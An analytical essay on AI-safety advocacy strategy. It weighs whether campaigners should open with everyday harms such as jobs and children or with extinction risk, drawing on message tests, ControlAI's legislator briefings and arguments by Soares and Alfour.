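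Toscano and Stone also ran an experiment that bears on the White House's offer. Each participant read about a candidate with a stated party and one position on AI, then said whether that position made them more or less likely to vote for the candidate. Support for making companies liable for harm to children helped candidates of both parties. Support for limiting state AI laws clearly hurt candidates among Republicans in some of the states studied, especially Michigan and Louisiana, but Republicans nationally were fairly neutral about it. A Republican who backed both might gain more support than he lost, but this is a guess because no participant read about a candidate with both positions.

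*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports a larger experiment on whether people want the same type of rule for different uses of AI. In December 2025, 14,239 people in seven countries saw pairs of invented proposals. The proposals varied at random in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international.

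Safety mattered most. Proposals that put safety first won about 56% of the time, compared with 44% for those that put innovation first, and the preference was similar for AI in the workplace, policing and war. Someone who wants safety first at work will probably want it for weapons too, which is encouraging for campaigners who hope to move from one issue to the other. However, none of the three areas involved children or extinction.

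People were less consistent about who should be in charge. They preferred governments to companies in policing and war but had no clear preference in the workplace. A campaign about jobs could therefore satisfy its supporters with a rule that lets companies supervise themselves. The same arrangement for frontier models would leave each developer to judge whether its own system was safe to release.

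## Should advocates lead with everyday harms?

Advocates have good reason to open with an everyday harm when they ask strangers to sign a petition, but much less when they brief a legislator. ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against superintelligence, tells politicians that AI could cause human extinction, and more than 100 British legislators have publicly backed its campaign. The two sides disagree about strategy partly because one cites evidence about the public and the other cites evidence about politicians. They also disagree about honesty and priorities, and message tests can't resolve that disagreement.

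### The case for starting with jobs and children

AI is a low priority for most voters, and Trippenbach and colleagues argue that elites and lobbyists decide issues the public isn't paying attention to. They conclude that because the technology lobby is powerful, advocates have to make voters care more about AI. The team's test suggests that messages about jobs and children will do this better than messages about extinction.

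They next argue that attention to everyday harms could lead to rules. A teenager's suicide after talking to a chatbot could lead to demands for safety testing before release, independent audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers, all of which could later cover catastrophic risk. They compare this with environmental policy, where separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy supply merged into one lasting cause. They consider campaigns on everyday harms necessary but not sufficient, because campaigners would have to keep presenting each harm as evidence that AI as a whole needs rules.

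The technology founder whose LessWrong essay reported the British trial also argues that a safeguard needs supporters who stay interested for years, as people worried about children have done for Britain's Online Safety Act. Over that time, companies can delay a rule before anyone drafts it, weaken the draft, and then work to undo the law.

The weakest part of this case is the claim that advocates need to cite everyday harms. Illinois passed its frontier AI law on arguments about catastrophe. Jacob Coxon's warning about extinction was the main reason the Senate held talks on a safety bill, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. But AI companies backed the Illinois law and the Senate talks stalled, so neither case shows that such a warning can overcome determined industry opposition.

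### The case for warning of extinction directly

In *The spectre haunting the AI safety community*, Gabriel Alfour (2026), who devised ControlAI's campaign, divides advocacy into four steps: getting people's attention, informing them, persuading them to care, and getting them to act. He finds persuasion the easiest, because people already care about staying alive. He thinks the harder problem is that most politicians have never heard the argument. In his view, many policy groups choose a milder subject because they mistakenly treat persuasion as the hard step.

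Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) made a similar case in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025). He argues that listeners take a warning less seriously when the speaker seems ashamed of it. At one dinner with an elected official, the boldest thing the other guests would say was that AI might help Iranians build nuclear material. The official replied that he was much more worried about superintelligence wiping out humanity, and that it could start in as little as three years.

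Soares also thinks that modest proposals make a grave warning harder to believe. By his account, SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required little more than annual safety reports. He says politicians saw it as an attempt to protect established companies, because people who really expected everyone to die would hardly ask for annual reports. A friend of his who helped draft the bill concluded instead that a slightly weaker version might have passed. Soares accepts that the veto fits both explanations.

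In the LessWrong discussion of *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, a critic asked who would have switched to supporting a stronger bill, since the companies and investors lobbying against the actual bill surely wouldn't have. Soares recalled telling the drafters that a blunter bill would be less likely to pass but better for public debate, though he admitted this could be hindsight. If he remembers correctly, he and a friend disagreed partly about the goal. A failed bill can still teach politicians what the danger is, but that won't satisfy someone who wanted it to become law.

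His other evidence is the response to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He and his co-author approached about seven national security professionals for endorsements, and five gave strong praise. But most elected officials declined to comment, and some praised the book only in private. This suggests that powerful people will listen to a blunt warning, but not that they will take political risks because of it.

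### Why legislators are a different audience

ControlAI's work provides more systematic evidence. By February 2026, 112 British legislators had backed its statement, which cites expert warnings of extinction and asks for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems. García Martínez's *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* reports that one in three of the lawmakers she had briefed by May 2025 gave public support. *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (2026) later put the figure at about one in two. The approach has also won support in Canada. Ishual reports briefing more than 135 legislators there since July 2025 in *You (yes You) might secretly be really good at xrisk advocacy!* (2026), and over 40 Canadian parliamentarians now publicly back a statement.

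García Martínez begins by showing a politician the Center for AI Safety's statement and its list of signatories, rather than telling a story about machines taking over. If she simply said that AI could cause extinction, the politician would ask how, and she would have to prove it. After reading the list, the politician asks instead why the people building AI are so worried. García Martínez then compares AI with bridges, medicines and aircraft, which have to meet safety standards before the public uses them.

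Expert authority worked much less well on the public, in the AI Impacts survey and the first dial tests, than on politicians. This is probably because a briefing lasts about 45 minutes and the politician can raise objections. If a politician suspects executives of exaggerating to attract investors, García Martínez can reply that Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak out and that some employees were willing to give up millions of dollars in shares. Someone reading a petition can't get an answer to their objections. Politicians also have to explain their positions to other people, and a list of Nobel laureates makes that easier.

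A commenter on Alfour's essay counted only 35 of the House of Commons' 650 members among the 112 signatories. The others sat in the House of Lords or in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. The commenter noted that 33 MPs had signed a motion about chatbots, much of it concerned with children, and concluded that 35 signatures were not hard to get. The comparison also suggests that a warning of extinction need not put MPs off any more than a warning about chatbots. It doesn't show which warning works better, because ControlAI had spent over a year on briefings and the effort behind the motion is unknown. Politicians who agree to a briefing may also be more open to the argument than those who refuse.

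Signing a statement is easy for a politician, but some have gone further. Eleven MPs from Labour, the Conservatives and Plaid Cymru sponsored an amendment on catastrophic AI risk, according to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*. In September 2026, more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support Alex Sobel's proposed ban on superintelligence (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The government said a ban was not the right approach. Direct warnings have won allies in Parliament but have not yet led to a law.

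ControlAI also needs public support. García Martínez takes opinion polls and press articles to her meetings, because politicians are more likely to engage with an issue if their constituents care about it. By January 2026, more than 30,000 people had used ControlAI's tools to send over 160,000 messages about extinction risk to American and British legislators. So warnings of extinction can mobilise tens of thousands of people. But ControlAI finds many of its supporters through advertising, and similar advertisements about jobs might have found more.

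#### One law, three audiences

Committed activists have already accepted the argument about extinction that puts many others off. *Reflections on PauseCon 2026* describes a gathering where PauseAI supporters made signs, trained to lobby and met congressional staff. They asked for a treaty between the United States and China to halt frontier AI, and for public statements on extinction risk. Trippenbach and colleagues note that warnings of extinction moved the AI safety community to act, but they think its members are unusual.

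An advocate of compulsory safety testing could approach the three audiences as follows.

| Audience | What the advocate needs | Sensible opening | How to raise catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strangers who might sign a petition | A signature after a few seconds' reading | A harm they recognise, such as a chatbot that hurt a child | In the demand, by saying that tests must also cover loss of control |
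| Legislators | Public support, then a vote | Which experts have warned of extinction, and why | From the start |
| Likely activists | Evenings and weekends for months | Whatever already worries them | From the start if it is why they came, otherwise at the first meeting |

Advocates can open with different harms, but they should make the same demand and present the same facts each time. A legislator who hears about extinction in a briefing may receive letters about chatbots the next day. If the letters ask only for age checks, the legislator could reasonably conclude that voters don't want the rest of what advocates are demanding.

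### Can advocates simply use both?

Fabrizio Gilardi's experiments found little sign that catastrophe headlines distract people from everyday harms. The University of Zurich quotes him as saying that public discourse "shouldn't be 'either-or'" and that people need to understand both immediate and future challenges. Social Change Lab, which ran the British trial, wants a movement to connect immediate and future harms. In Waging Nonviolence's *Where is the AI safety movement*, it suggests linking wrongful arrests caused by biased algorithms to insiders' warnings of existential risk.

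This is good advice for a movement, whose members can divide up the work, but it is less useful to someone writing a single message, who still has to decide what to put first.

Some advocates object to using everyday harms as an opening for arguments about catastrophic risk. The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, says its co-executive director Amba Kak wants people to see AI as something "affecting people's material lives". For someone who shares this view, a campaign about jobs is meant to protect workers, whether or not it leads to rules on superintelligence. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) describes the underlying difference as one between treating AI as a problem of control and as a problem of justice.

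Some people worried about extinction also firmly separate everyday harms from AI safety. A reader replying to an article in Transformer argued that unemployment is a problem of governance, not safety, and that unemployed people therefore have no special claim to representation in the AI safety movement. This reader and a trade union might work well together until one of them had to compromise.

### Does an everyday opening hide the real reason?

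An advocate who fears extinction from AI might talk only about deepfakes because that message tests better. Alfour considers it dishonest for people who work in AI policy and have this fear not to say so clearly, whatever the tactical benefits. In its 2024 communications strategy, MIRI gives a more practical reason for being blunt. It wants to keep its reputation as "straight shooters", even if some people ignore it or stop inviting it to meetings in the short term.

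ControlAI has faced this accusation over its campaign against deepfakes, which it ran before it concentrated on superintelligence. A commenter on Alfour's essay said that the campaign exaggerated the problem and was probably a way to slow AI down. Alfour denied that the campaign was misleading.

Opponents can also use message tests against campaigners. In *How anti-AI propaganda hurts the public*, Andrew Ng, who founded the education company DeepLearning.AI, tells readers to expect a flood of anti-AI messages and notes that job loss and harm to children motivate people to act. He says he takes these harms seriously but accuses "anti-AI propagandists" of making one-sided arguments that serve their own organisations. A campaigner who has concealed a fear of human extinction would struggle to answer that charge.

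The real figures are unknown, but suppose that opening with everyday harms wins 60 supporters per 1,000 readers and opening with extinction wins 40. If half of the 60 would leave on learning that the advocate's main concern is extinction, the everyday opening still keeps more supporters on average unless the chance of their finding out is above two-thirds. If nine in ten would leave, that threshold falls to 37%. The loss could be worse with legislators, because an advocate has to deal with the same few hundred people for years.

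Advocates can reply that choosing what to say first is different from hiding something. A parent can sincerely fear both chatbots and extinction, open with chatbots, and explain the larger fear in the next paragraph. This removes most of the risk of being exposed for hiding that fear. It also answers Alfour's objection if the explanation is clear enough, but not if readers have to search the campaign's website for it.

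A campaign can also choose a spokesperson whose main concern is everyday harm. The New York Times' *From Indiana to Idaho, a Backlash Against A.I. Gathers Momentum* (2026) describes Humans First, a conservative group that grew out of the Center for AI Safety. The group's chair, Amy Kremer, says she got involved because of social media and the lack of regulation. If that is her reason, she has no hidden motive, but the group should still be open about its origins.

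Being open about motives doesn't excuse false claims. A campaign that repeats false figures about water use would be misleading even if its organisers said at the outset that they feared extinction. Masley, who is very worried about advanced AI, has spent much of his time correcting claims about data centres' environmental impact, and people ask him why he doesn't let the errors pass for the sake of AI safety.

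### Would it win the wrong rules?

Trippenbach and colleagues accept that a campaign on everyday harms might win only age limits or parental controls, which could calm the public without giving regulators any new ability to deal with catastrophe. According to Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents*, President Trump was making similar gestures on child safety and electricity prices by March 2026, while seeking to override state regulation.

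The LessWrong essay proposes that the public make the issue impossible to ignore while experts write effective rules. This works only if angry people accept the experts' demands, but opponents of a data centre already have a demand of their own. Masley thinks their backlash is a good opportunity to get more people thinking about AI but is unlikely to improve safety by itself. ControlAI does not support data centre moratoriums because they don't address the extinction risk from superintelligence.

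Leading with extinction doesn't guarantee strong rules either. In its British statement, ControlAI calls for "binding regulation" without specifying what companies would have to do, so a government could satisfy it with a weak law. Advocates who want models tested for loss of control have to ask for that explicitly, whichever harm they lead with.

Anger can also lead to violence. *AI populism's warning shots* reports that someone fired 13 shots at the home of an Indiana councillor who had approved a data centre, and left a note opposing such projects. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reports that an attacker who targeted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, drew on warnings of extinction. The article suggests that the AI safety community raised the alarm before building a broad coalition to turn people's anger into political action. If that is right, a campaign on either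 kind of harm should give frightened people something peaceful and useful to do.

### Would it tie the cause to one party?

Everyday harms can easily become partisan. For example, a Republican who dislikes the attack on billionaires in Blue Rose Research's script about jobs could also reject the script's warning. The founder's essay compares this with American climate policy, which suffered for two decades after it became one party's cause.

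But that script is partisan mainly because of whom it blames and what remedies it proposes. Trump voters also favoured helping displaced workers, and Humans First is campaigning against AI from the right. Concern about children also crosses party lines.

Warnings of extinction could become partisan too. Bernie Sanders, a left-wing senator, has proposed a ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). If he became the most prominent advocate of that cause, some conservatives might turn against it. ControlAI tries to avoid this by briefing politicians of every party, and supporters of a law on jobs or chatbots could do the same. Whether a cause becomes partisan probably depends more on its advocates' choice of allies and remedies than on which harm they emphasize.

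### Have the events of 2026 overtaken the tests?

The American message test and the British trial came before the Hugging Face incident and Coxon's resignation. Axios argues that people outside the AI companies increasingly hear the warnings as a safety alarm. It asks readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety announcing, just before take-off, that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. The comparison makes extinction feel somewhat more familiar than it did in earlier messages.

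An extinction warning now seems able to attract a large audience. Care2's *AI Insiders Put the Odds of Human Extinction at 10 Percent*, a petition for binding federal safety laws, had 29,455 signatures by late October 2026, about as many as the British petition about data centres later drew. These totals aren't a fair basis for ranking the two arguments, because the petitions appeared on different sites in different countries. But they weaken the claim that extinction is useless as an argument in a mass petition.

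Defenders of the everyday approach can reply that the new alarm may fade. Americans were already unhappy about jobs, power bills and data centres before the risk of extinction became news, and those problems will continue when the headlines stop. The founder's essay cites COVID-19 as a warning, because political interest in preventing pandemics faded as normal life returned. Writing for ControlAI, Miotti (2026) draws a different lesson in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* and urges governments to act now instead of waiting for another warning shot.

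The old ranking is therefore less reliable than it was, though no evidence yet shows that it has reversed. A campaigner planning a petition now should test both openings, everyday harms and catastrophic risk, on a small audience before spending most of the budget.

### Who would change their mind?

If a new trial found that a message about jobs won twice as many signatures for compulsory safety testing as a message about extinction, Trippenbach and colleagues would have much better support for their strategy. At least for petitions, Soares would have to give up one of his arguments, that milder concerns are often no more acceptable to listeners. Alfour would have to accept that persuading the public is harder than he thought, but he could still hold that silence about extinction is dishonest. Gilardi could still say that people need to understand both kinds of harm.

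If the extinction message won by the same margin instead, Trippenbach and colleagues would lose their main reason for leading with jobs, but Kak would still want to protect people's livelihoods. She and a campaigner against extinction could agree on every survey result and still disagree about a bill like the House draft of June 2026, which offered federal duties on catastrophic risk in return for a freeze on some state laws.
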